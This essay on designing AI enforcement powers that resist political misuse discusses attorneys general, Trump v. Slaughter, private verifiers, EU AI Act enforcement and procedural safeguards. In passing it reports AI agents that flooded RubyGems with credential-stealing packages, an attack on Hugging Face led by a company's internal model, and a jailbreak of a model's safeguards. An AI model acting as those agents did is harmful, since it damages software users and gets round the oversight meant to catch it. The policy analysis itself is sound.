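Attorneys general tend to act in coalitions, often with members of their own party, so fifty offices may behave more like a handful of blocs. This makes a lawsuit by a single office less likely but puts more pressure on a developer when a bloc acts. An unjustified investigation usually costs a developer much less than losing a real case, although a small nonprofit may not survive either.

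A single state can also seek a remedy with national effects. According to Xinhua, some of the October suits ask courts to limit work on self-improving AI models unless the models are proven to follow human values. That may be a sensible policy, but if an Iowa court ordered it, OpenAI could hardly limit the work only in Iowa. A judge applying a consumer statute would then be setting a national rule at the request of one state's elected official.

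## Choosing among federal agencies, private verifiers and foreign regulators

When a single state can win a remedy that affects the whole country, a national regulator looks more attractive. For most of the last century, Congress set up independent commissions to keep national regulators at some distance from the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the commissions' main protection, so people who want an enforcer the president can't direct now have to consider private bodies, private lawsuits and foreign governments.

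### The independent commission

Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and the statute let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". According to Lawfare, fixed terms were meant to provide continuity between administrations, and having members from both parties was meant to expose decisions to competing views. Both features depended on the removal protection, because a president who can fire commissioners at will can shorten any term and remove the other party's members.

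President Franklin Roosevelt challenged that protection by firing William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who opposed the New Deal. Humphrey died during the dispute, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", not executive, so its members didn't have to answer to the president. Congress later used the same design for dozens of agencies.

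In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of any fault and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that because the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, officials who use that power must answer to the president, and that they do so only if the president can dismiss them. Voters then know "whom to blame—and whom to fire", he wrote, if officials use their power badly. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties, all of which he considered executive.

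Roberts also argued that agencies protected from the president don't escape politics, because they come to depend more on Congress. The 1983 study that Dickinson cites and Mehta and colleagues' study of merger reviews both support this argument. Humphrey was not a neutral expert either. Justice Gorsuch recalls in his concurrence that Humphrey apparently owed his seat mainly to party loyalty and had close connections with lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed.

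The accountability argument is much weaker for a decision about one company. Americans choose a president every four years on many issues at once, and hardly anyone will base their vote on whether the FTC dropped a case against an AI developer. Voters can't blame a president for favouritism they never hear about, and a president in a second term can't run again.

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, wrote that the old design had stopped agencies from becoming instruments that could be "turned against political enemies with one hand" and used to reward allies with the other. She argued that the FTC had still been accountable, since presidents usually chose its chair and could influence its budget, and its priorities had visibly changed from one administration to the next.

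Commentators disagree about how much the ruling will change. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, expects only a minor increase in executive power, and Notice & Comment argues that party polarization overwhelmed the ideal of neutral expert commissions long ago. They may well be right about broad policy, which already followed elections, but the loss is greater in individual cases, where a commissioner from the other party can read the file, vote against a weak investigation and publish a dissent. When the FTC sent its demand to Media Matters in May 2025, two months after the firings, it had no Democratic commissioner to do this. According to Axios' *What the Supreme Court's decision means for the FTC* (2026), there is no realistic chance that it will have one again during this administration.

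### Why the Federal Reserve is different

The Supreme Court treated the central bank differently in a second decision on the same day. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over alleged mortgage fraud before her appointment. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to leave her in office while her lawsuit continued, because she had not received proper notice of the charge and a chance to answer it. The Court also held that Congress may protect the governors from dismissal without cause.

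Roberts relied mainly on history. In 1791 the First Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders. Private shareholders also chose 20 of the 25 directors of its successor, chartered in 1816. The founders feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage the country's credit. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve belongs to that tradition.

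A similar suspicion could damage an AI regulator, since a developer refused permission would wonder whether a competitor had better political connections. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only monetary policy should get an exemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). That is a good policy question, but the legal answer depends on eighteenth-century precedent, which AI regulation lacks. Congress can't safely give the job to the Federal Reserve either, because the Supreme Court, in a footnote, declined to suggest that the bank could take on regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

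The Cook case also shows a weakness in the old protection, because a president who can dismiss an official only for cause may search for one. The Court said that the seriousness of the alleged misconduct and its connection to the official's duties both matter, since otherwise almost any past misstep could serve as a pretext. An AI commissioner with the same protection would still have needed judges willing to examine the president's reasons.

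### What Congress can still build

Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling almost certainly ends removal protection at the other regulatory commissions. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that the Senate must still confirm new commissioners, that the president can't fill vacant seats with acting commissioners, and that party-balance rules remain in effect for now. National Law Review doubts that the party-balance rules are secure, because presidents who may fire commissioners at will can argue that Congress may not restrict whom they nominate.

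Congress could also make it harder for a commission to act. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority of votes. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes to penalize a developer and no party may hold more than three seats. At least one member from the minority party must then agree. If a president fired the two minority members, the remaining three still couldn't penalize a developer under a law that always requires four votes, but they could under one that requires four-fifths of the members in office.

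The stricter version protects critics but makes favouritism easier. A president who wants to shield a friendly developer can stop the commission from acting by firing two members. The Federal Election Commission similarly needs four of its six votes to open an investigation, and neither party can hold more than three seats. It has often deadlocked, and in 2025 it lost so many members that it could no longer make most enforcement decisions.

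A body that only investigates might still be independent. The majority in *Slaughter* acknowledged that Congress can create offices without executive power, and gave powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as an example. Congress could try to create a board that studies AI incidents and reports to Congress but cannot sue or make rules. National Law Review considers the remaining room for independent bodies narrow, and Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, among the agencies at risk.

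In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a commission of perhaps five members, though he thinks Congress is unlikely to have the power to make it independent. He suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. A court couldn't enforce that promise, and it wouldn't bind the next president, but it would at least make a political firing more embarrassing.

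Whether a new federal AI regulator is a commission or an office inside the Commerce Department therefore matters less than it did. A commission still offers public votes and, if the president tolerates them, dissents. Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given commissions such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them. For most agencies it is too late to act on that concern, because a president can veto any attempt to take the powers back. Congress has not yet created an AI regulator, so it can still take presidential control into account when deciding how much power to grant.

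### How private verification would work

According to Lawfare, the remaining choice is between an agency without political independence and a system that relies partly on private regulators. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* calls the Supreme Court ruling an opportunity for AI oversight. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) likewise prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

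Dean Ball, later a Trump administration official, had already designed such a system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). A legislature would create a commission to license private verifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each verifier would publish safety and security standards and annually audit the developers that volunteer for its certification.

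In return, the developer gets protection from tort lawsuits (claims for wrongful injury) when someone else misuses its model. If a criminal used a certified model to plan a fraud, the victims couldn't sue the developer. The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the verifier can withdraw it from a developer that stops complying. Consumer-protection and civil-rights laws would still apply.

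This system does well on one important part of the test for political misuse, because a developer that loses its certificate can keep selling its model and faces the same lawsuits as an uncertified company. Losing the certificate would be a harsher penalty if insurers or government buyers began to require certification, since a voluntary certificate would then work much like a licence.

### Capture by the companies that pay

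A verifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to pass them. Ball's main safeguard is a collective penalty. If the commission finds that a verifier has ignored violations, it can revoke the verifier's licence, and every developer certified by that verifier loses its protection. Careful developers would therefore avoid a lenient verifier, because they could lose their protection through another client's failure.

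Some simple arithmetic shows when this might fail. Suppose that a verifier will lose a client if it fails that client's audit, and will lose all its revenue if it wrongly passes the client and the commission finds out. If the client pays a share *f* of the verifier's revenue and the chance of revocation is *r*, then leniency pays when

**r < f**

With six clients paying equal fees, the chance of revocation must exceed about 17% to keep the verifier honest. If one client pays half the fees, that chance must exceed 50%. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so each would probably pay a large share of its verifier's fees. The commission may also hesitate to revoke the licence of a verifier that serves most of the industry, which would lower the chance of revocation when it needs to be high.

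Ball also suggests making verifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many may come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards. These rules address personal conflicts but not verifiers' dependence on fees. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for that dependence in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

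Measuring pollution is much easier than determining whether an AI model might deceive its testers, so repeat checks would be less conclusive for AI. The experiment still suggests that how a verifier is paid can matter more than its expertise. Ball wants developers to choose their verifiers, because competition would hold down costs and encourage better methods. Random assignment would reduce that competition but make audits more honest.

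### Politics and the power to approve

Private verifiers need a body to license them, and Ball proposes a federal commission. It would combine senior officials, such as the head of the government's standards institute, with members appointed by Congress and the president. But the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress cannot appoint members of a body that enforces federal law. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the other members, because granting and revoking licences looks like executive power. That power would give the president control over the verifiers' regulator.

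The government already oversees universities in this way. American students can use federal aid only at institutions approved by a private accreditor, and the Education Department decides which accreditors to recognise. During his 2024 campaign, Trump called accreditation a "secret weapon" against universities. In June 2025 the department told Columbia University's accreditor that Columbia no longer appeared to meet the accreditor's standards because of the university's alleged failure to protect Jewish students. The accreditor soon warned Columbia that its accreditation might be in jeopardy. The complaint may have had merit, and the department could not withdraw Columbia's accreditation itself. But an accreditor that ignored such a letter would have had to consider the risk of losing its own recognition.

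An official could put the same pressure on an AI verifier by threatening to revoke its licence. Revocation would hurt all the verifier's clients, which makes the threat stronger because they would have reason to press the verifier to drop the developer that had angered the government. The *Vullo* decision forbids such coercion, but the developer would have to prove that the official made the threat.

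Ball tries to prevent this by keeping the commission's task narrow. It would judge applicants mainly on technical ability, the statute would forbid it to consider other matters, and it would have no broad power to make rules. Licensing several verifiers also helps, since a developer dropped by one can apply to another. The limits on the commission would give a wronged verifier a good argument in court, but they do less to prevent leniency.

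States could run the system without the president. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private verifiers and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That design avoids *Slaughter*, but it gives an elected partisan the power to approve verifiers.

### Private lawsuits

An administration can't protect a friendly developer from private lawsuits by doing nothing, and judges and juries decide the result. Ball criticizes tort law because people with no expertise, chosen more or less at random, would write the first real standards for AI. That is a serious drawback for safety, but it helps guard against political misuse, because a president can't choose the jurors or replace them when he dislikes their verdict.

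Lawsuits are much less useful for enforcing a promise before anyone gets hurt. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered an injury or face an imminent one, so usually nobody can sue if a developer skips a promised safety test and nothing goes wrong. Ball points out that even after an injury, most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they rarely establish the facts in public or set a precedent. Only about half the money awarded reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries. Plaintiffs also tend to pursue the richest defendant, who may not be the most to blame.

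The law usually leaves it to the attorney general to enforce promises about a charitable mission. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested whether a donor could enforce them too. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in 2018. He started a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the purpose of his donations. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. In January 2026 she decided that a jury should hear the case and rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk lacked standing because he had donated through intermediaries.

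That approach to donor standing could help where an attorney general favours a company. But few people give a charity enough to justify a lawsuit, and even a donor with standing must sue before a legal deadline and prove that the gift carried enforceable conditions.

Musk had much to gain from weakening OpenAI. His company xAI competes with it, and in February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. California's attorney general declined to join his suit against OpenAI. A rival's motive doesn't make a claim false, and a rival may be the only private party with the money and technical knowledge to pursue it. Courts therefore generally consider whether the defendant broke a legal duty rather than why the plaintiff sued.

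A plaintiff's motive matters more for the remedy and the settlement. A competitor may ask for an order that delays products without making them safer, or drop the case for money without getting the broken promise fixed. Judges can guard against such orders by limiting the remedy to the violation, but they have less control over a private settlement. Private plaintiffs can also have political power. Musk, for example, worked in the White House for part of 2025.

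### The European Commission

No American president can dismiss the members of the European Commission, the European Union's executive body. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that place general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on the European market. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that only the Commission can enforce these duties. Its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, far more than California's SB 53 allows for a violation.

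The EU AI Act gives developers more protection than Anthropic had against the Commerce Department in June 2026. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer and let the developer respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The legal grounds are weaker. Developers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents", but LawAI points out that legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems and never adapted it to the underlying models. The relevant part covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face wouldn't count. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches in its guidelines, but these don't bind companies or courts. It is also unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally,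 like the one mainly responsible for that attack.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI wants the Commission and the courts to read the reporting duty broadly, in line with its purpose. That would give regulators valuable information. But the Commission, which prosecutes violations, would then also be deciding how far the law extends, and it could fine a developer that had honestly read the duty more narrowly. Amending the definition of a reportable incident would be slower but safer.

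The Commission has also said companies that sign its voluntary Code of Practice can expect "increased trust". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission announced this leniency in advance and offered it to every company, but outsiders cannot easily measure how much leniency a signatory receives or whether all signatories receive the same amount.

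American officials often accuse the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Most of the leading AI developers outside China are American, so even neutral enforcement would fall mainly on them, and a count of investigations by nationality is weak evidence of bias. A better test is whether the Commission treats Mistral and Chinese developers the same way as American ones after comparable incidents. This is worth checking because France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, and Mistral lobbied for lighter ones. Those governments wanted to protect European companies, and they nominate members of the Commission, which now enforces the rules.

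Pressure from Washington works in the opposite direction. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. A few days later the Commission reportedly postponed an antitrust fine on Google after its trade commissioner raised concerns about a pending deal on car tariffs. It still fined Google €2.95 billion that week, and Trump threatened to retaliate. In December the State Department banned Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen EU technology law, from entering the United States. The Google fine suggests that the Commission can withstand such pressure, but a regulator whose colleagues are negotiating a trade deal has a reason to be lenient that is unrelated to AI safety.

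A president could also use trade threats to defend a friendly developer against the European Commission, but not a critic. The Act also lets European regulators share confidential material with their American counterparts. That would help both governments respond to a dangerous model, but a developer that reports an incident to European regulators may worry about which American officials will read the report.

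The table compares these enforcers with state attorneys general. The ratings are rough judgements and cover only pressure on the enforcer, not its competence or the size of its penalties.

| Enforcer | American presidents | Political parties | Industry | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New federal AI commission | High: the president can dismiss every member | High: the minority party's members can disappear | Moderate: it needs developers' expertise | Low |
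| Private verifiers with federal approval | Moderate to high: through the power to revoke their licences | Moderate: approval policy can change after an election | High: developers choose and pay them | Low |
| Private verifiers with state approval | Low, unless Congress overrides the state law | Moderate to high: an elected official may license them | High: the same dependence on fees | Low |
| Private plaintiffs | Low | Low, though some have political allies | High when a competitor sues | Low |
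| State attorneys general | Low | High: most run for office on a party ticket | Moderate: some protect local employers | Low |
| European Commission | Moderate: tariffs and travel bans | Low for American parties | Moderate: European developers lobby it too | High: member states have companies to protect |

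## Writing an enforcement power that resists misuse

Every enforcer is open to pressure from somebody, so a legislature that creates a power over AI developers also has to limit what a biased official could do with it. It can set limits at each stage of a case, from the facts officials need to open it to when their order expires. Each limit makes honest officials somewhat slower or less flexible, and several that protect developers who criticize officials also give those officials excuses not to act against developers they favor.

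### What officials must find

An enforcement power with a narrow factual trigger applies only to specific conduct that an outsider can check, such as releasing a model without a promised test, so officials can't penalize a developer merely for seeming irresponsible or disloyal. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California enforced such a limit when she held that Anthropic's open refusal of a contract term did not fit a law about sabotage by an "adversary". The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's action under a looser law. Drafters can make a trigger harder to stretch by listing conduct it doesn't cover. If the looser law had excluded openly disclosed limits on a product's use from what counts as manipulation, the Pentagon would have had a much weaker case.

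The export order of June 2026 had no clear trigger. Anthropic wrote afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) was serious enough to act on. The company is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

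The flaw that led to the order would have scored low on the first of these, if Anthropic is right that weaker public models could do the same. A legal trigger that required a large gain over existing tools would therefore probably not have applied. But developers have an interest in scoring their own flaws as minor, so someone else must score them.

A legislature can forbid the agency head to act without a written finding from the agency's technical staff. An official with a grudge must then persuade those experts or replace them. The Commerce Department already had suitable staff in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, these staff tested the company's safeguards before and after the June repairs and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that account is right, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have struggled to get a finding that justified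 a worldwide shutdown.

The staff's finding should also be public. In the HPE merger case, outsiders learned of the antitrust staff's objections only because several states obtained the documents in court. If the finding were published, a department head could still overrule the staff but would have to do so openly. Testing a model and writing up the results takes days or weeks, and the staff must remove details that would help an attacker before publishing.

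Agencies can ignore such requirements, as the Pentagon did when the official negotiating with Anthropic wrote the risk assessment himself. Government lawyers argued that this and other procedural errors were harmless. Lin disagreed because she could not rule out that fuller information would have changed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's mind. Another judge might have accepted the argument, so a statute should void any order issued without the required finding.

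### Notice and correction for licence holders

Prior process stops officials from punishing first and looking for reasons later. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies act, already gives it to licence holders. Section 558(c), in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, covers three situations:

- When somebody applies for a licence, the agency must decide "within a reasonable time".
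- Before an agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to show that it complies or to start complying.
- When the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides.

The second rule gives a developer time to fix a fault before it loses permission to operate, but it also lets a careless developer break a rule once with little penalty. The third rule stops officials from closing a business by ignoring its renewal application. The first rule is the weakest because it sets no fixed deadline, and a developer waiting to release a new model has no existing licence to operate under in the meantime.

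The notice rule doesn't apply if the licence holder acted wilfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". In *George Steinberg and Son, Inc. v. Butz* (1974), a produce dealer argued that it was owed a second chance because a hearing officer had not found its violations wilful. The appeals court sided with the Agriculture Department, and agencies have since relied on the decision to argue that careless disregard of a rule counts as wilful. The public interest exception could be even broader, because an official who revokes a licence will nearly always say that the public interest demands it.

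A federal rule on explosives licences, ATF's *Opportunity for compliance*, shows how to limit exceptions to advance notice. Before revoking a licence, the agency normally gives the holder its reasons and 15 days to respond. An official who wants to skip this step must claim an exception in the revocation notice, so the agency can't first claim an emergency months later in court. An AI law could copy this rule but leave out its "public interest" exception.

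Section 558(c) would not have helped Anthropic in June, because Congress exempted export controls from this part of the Act in 2018. But section 558(b), which forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority, helped Anthropic in Lin's court. She applied it to nine agencies that had ordered staff to stop using Claude, even though the government described most of these orders as "internal IT housekeeping".

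### The special rules for church audits

Congress gave churches stronger protection in 1984. Gonzalez, Miller and Jones, in *Update on Churches Examinations Under IRC 7611*, an IRS training text, explain that Congress wanted to limit confrontations between church and state and settle tax questions quickly, without needless searches of church records. Section 7611 of the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code* sets out the steps:

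1. A senior Treasury official must reasonably believe, from facts recorded in writing, that the church may not qualify for exemption or may owe tax.
2. The IRS sends the church a notice that explains its concerns.
3. At least 15 days later, the IRS may send a second notice, which lists the records it wants to see and offers a meeting. It must enclose the documents it has gathered, unless freedom-of-information law lets it withhold them. An IRS lawyer also gets the notice and can object, but the objection is only advisory.
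4. After at least another 15 days, examiners can inspect church records, but only as far as they need to in order to determine the tax.
5. The IRS must finish within two years of the second notice, or within 90 days of the first if it never sends a second. Lawsuits and some delays by the church stop the clock.
6. The IRS can revoke the exemption only if its lawyer confirms in writing that the staff substantially followed these steps, and approves the revocation.

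If the IRS closes a church's case without a penalty or a request for significant changes, it generally can't raise the same issue again for five years without special written approval. A church can also go to court as soon as the examiner issues a final report, while other charities must first complete an internal appeal.

These rules would make it hard for junior staff to pick targets by name, as the IRS did with Tea Party groups. The deadline matters too, because some of those groups' applications stayed open for more than a year beyond the limit for a church audit. But the first step protects churches much less against political leaders, because the Treasury Secretary or a senior delegate supplies the written belief. A president who wanted to pursue a church would need to influence only a few people.

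The IRS's case against All Saints Church in Pasadena shows the rules in use. In 2005 the agency began asking about an antiwar sermon that a former rector had preached two days before the 2004 presidential election. The church refused to comply with a summons. In September 2007 the IRS told the church that it had broken the ban on campaigning but closed the case without a penalty. All Saints kept its exemption but was under investigation for more than two years.

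Section 7611 requires a senior official to approve IRS inquiries into churches, and critics complain that it prevents enforcement. The law defines that official partly by comparison with the head of an IRS region, but the IRS abolished its regions after a reorganisation in 1998. In 2009 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to enforce a summons against the Living Word Christian Center because the official who had approved the inquiry was not senior enough. The IRS proposed a new rule that year but left it unfinished for years. In 2012 an IRS manager said that the agency had suspended church audits, and the agency replied that the manager had misspoken.

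Starting in 2008, pastors organised by a conservative legal group endorsed candidates from the pulpit to provoke a test case. More than 2,000 took part, and the IRS reportedly audited only one. The Freedom From Religion Foundation, a secularist group, sued the agency in 2012 for failing to act.

The complaint has merit, but the section may not be the main cause. The IRS also had little money for church audits and may have feared losing a free-speech test case. Courts do enforce summonses in religious cases, as Church Law & Tax's *Religious Corporation's Attempt to Block IRS Summons Rejected by Federal District Court* reports. The section also covers any organisation that claims to be a church, which gives advocacy groups a reason to call themselves churches. The Family Research Council, a conservative lobbying group, obtained church status in 2020.

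Extending these rules to all charities would leave two gaps. First, if the IRS skips a step, a church can pause enforcement of a summons until the agency corrects the mistake, but it can't sue over the violation or use it as a defence. Second, the rules don't apply to criminal investigations, so they wouldn't have covered the criminal cases the IRS opened against left-wing groups in 2026.

### Emergencies and the size of the penalty

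A law that requires notice needs an emergency exception, because a warning can sometimes prompt the harm the law is meant to prevent. Courts let officials freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before hearing from the group, since the group could otherwise move the money. The closest AI case is a developer about to publish a dangerous model's weights, because nobody could recall them afterward. Officials usually have more time to give notice when a model stays on the developer's servers, although attackers could still do damage in a few days.

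An exception that lets officials act before a hearing should require them to name the expected harm, explain why it would probably happen before a hearing could be held, and go to a judge within days. They shouldn't be able to claim urgency while the government keeps using the same product for the same purpose. That condition would have stopped Hegseth from skipping Anthropic's hearing, since his department was still using Claude. The drawback is that officials may have to hear from the developer before they can act on a slowly growing danger.

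Graduated penalties stop officials from threatening to close a company over a small fault. An agency would first order a correction, then impose fines, then restrict one function of a model, and only then seek the model's withdrawal. Both supply-chain laws already require a finding that milder measures won't work, but a statute should also require officials to include the analysis behind that finding, which Hegseth left out.

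A correction order might have been enough in June. Anthropic developed a new safeguard within the 18 days of the shutdown and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though losing its best product may have made the company work faster. A rich developer might also treat the smaller penalties as a business expense, so fines should rise with revenue, and an agency should be able to skip steps after repeated breaches.

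### Political contacts and decisions not to act

If officials must record every outside contact about a named company, they will find it harder to hide an instruction or a favour. One model is section 557(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies to formal hearings. An official who receives a private message about the merits from an interested person outside the agency must put the message on the public record, or a summary of it if it was oral. In 1993, in a dispute over logging in spotted owl habitat, a federal appeals court held that this rule covered the president and White House staff. After *Slaughter*, another court might be less willing to restrict a president's conversations with officials the president controls.

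Most investigations and orders never involve a formal hearing, so an AI law would need its own log of contacts about particular developers. The log should exclude general policy instructions, or officials will fill it with routine entries that make the important ones hard to find. A log would also help enforce section 7217, which makes some White House requests for tax audits a crime but does nothing to preserve evidence of them. People may still leave contacts out, as HPE did in its Tunney Act disclosures, and the judge approved its settlement anyway. A stronger law would presume that an order was improper if officials had concealed a contact about it. None of this restrains a president who attacks a company openly on social media, though the posts can help the company in court.

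Requiring an agency to explain why it declined to act is the main defence against favouritism. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally can't review an agency's refusal to enforce, but it left Congress free to write guidelines that a judge can apply. Campaign finance law goes further by letting a person whose complaint the Federal Election Commission dismisses ask a court to review the dismissal. If the court finds the dismissal contrary to law and the commission doesn't act within 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged offender directly.

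In 2018 the D.C. Circuit weakened this right by ruling that it could not review a dismissal in which the commissioners had relied on their discretion over which cases to bring. Lawyers could then protect a dismissal from review by adding a sentence about priorities. A new statute should expressly let judges review such reasons. The right will still take up staff time, especially if competitors file complaints to harass each other, and the agency may have to keep names private until it decides, so that an unfounded accusation doesn't do lasting harm.

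### How long developers have waited

The table counts days from the first action in each dispute.

| Government action | First relief | End of the dispute or first full ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable and Mythos, June 12, 2026 | Day 14: some organisations regain Mythos | Day 18: Lutnick withdraws the order |
| Orders against Anthropic that Lin reviewed, from February 27, 2026 | Day 27: injunction | Day 181: judgment for Anthropic |
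| Exclusion under section 4713, March 3, 2026 | None | Day 206: ruling for the Pentagon |
| FTC demand to Media Matters, May 2025 | About three months: injunction | About a year: the FTC withdraws the demand |

The first injunction took slightly longer than the table suggests because Lin (2026) delayed its effect by seven days. The total was 34 days, nearly twice as long as Anthropic took to negotiate an end to the export order. The disputes were different, but a developer comparing them could reasonably conclude that giving the government what it wants is quicker than suing.

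A fast decision also does not guarantee relief. Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Lin granted an injunction after 17 days, and the D.C. Circuit refused one after 30.

Anthropic, valued at $965 billion at the time of the export order (Fortune, 2026), could afford to wait. A small developer might not. A hypothetical one has $6 million in the bank, spends $1 million a month and earns $800,000 a month, all from one model, so it would normally last 30 months. An order that takes the model offline ends its revenue and adds $300,000 a month in legal fees. It then loses $1.3 million a month and runs out of money after about 140 days.

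The company would survive the 18 days of the export order and the 34 days before an injunction took effect. Without an injunction, it would go bankrupt about six weeks before a judgment on day 181. Even with one, it would reach that judgment with only enough money for about another month if a third of its customers never came back. Investors might rescue it, but many would hesitate to fund a company that the government calls a security threat.

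For an AI developer, getting a penalty suspended quickly matters more than eventually winning the case. A statute could require the agency to defend an emergency order before a judge within three days, and the judge to decide within seven whether to suspend it. The agency should have to justify keeping the penalty in force, because it has the evidence. According to the brief Anthropic (2026) filed in Washington, the company did not receive the Pentagon's formal determination under section 4713 until March 19, ten days after it sued. But a judge who must rule quickly may have little evidence and may let a dangerous model back on the market.

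### Expiry and renewal

Expiry dates limit what a later government inherits. Lutnick said he could reimpose the June restrictions, and the FTC used a 2022 resolution to investigate Media Matters three years later. If orders and authorisations lapse after a year, officials have to justify renewing them with current facts.

An expiry date on an enforcement power works best when the legislature has to vote to renew it and both parties have been targets of the power. Presidents can renew a declared national emergency by themselves, and they have done so every year for the Iran emergency that began in 1979. Congress let the law on independent counsels expire in 1999 because these prosecutors had pursued senior officials of both parties, and neither party was keen to keep them.

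A lapse can also do damage. A law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on September 30, 2025, during a budget dispute, and Congress took about six weeks to restore it. An AI law could reduce this risk by setting its expiry date well away from elections and budget deadlines.

Drafters should put the expiry date on the government's power rather than on the developer's permission, because a developer whose licence ends every year has to keep pleasing officials. If a law must use temporary licences, it should copy the renewal rule in section 558(c), so that the licence stays in force if officials don't respond.

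### A rule for a skipped safety test

Suppose a developer's published safety plan says that an outside laboratory will test each new model for its ability to assist cyberattacks before release. The developer then releases a model without the test. A rule for this case might say:

1. A developer breaks this law if it releases a model without completing a test that its published plan made a condition of release. The plan that was in force 60 days before release applies.
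2. On release, the developer must publish who ran each required test and when.
3. Only the agency's technical staff can find a breach. They must publish the finding, and a penalty without one is void.
4. The developer then has 15 days to answer and 30 days to complete the test. If it does so and the model passes, it pays at most 0.1% of its annual revenue.
5. A developer that misses the deadline, or skips another test within three years, pays up to 1%. Only a court can order a model's withdrawal, and only if the model fails the test or the developer still refuses to run it.
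6. In an emergency that the technical staff have confirmed in writing, the agency can restrict the dangerous function immediately. The restriction ends after ten days unless a judge extends it.
7. The agency must publish every outside contact about the developer within 30 days.
8. The agency must answer a documented complaint, with reasons, within 60 days. If it declines to act or doesn't answer, a state attorney general can bring the case.
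9. A judge must decide within seven days whether to suspend a penalty, and the agency must justify keeping it.
10. Penalty orders lapse after a year, and the law lapses after five years unless Congress renews it.

Suppose that, under a neutral administration, the staff notice a gap in the developer's list of tests and publish a finding on day 20. The developer runs the missing test by day 50, and the model passes. If the developer has revenue of $200 million, it pays a fine of up to $200,000. The process is fair, but if launching early earned the developer $2 million, the fine won't deter it from skipping a test once. And if the model fails the test on day 50, customers will already have been using it for seven weeks.

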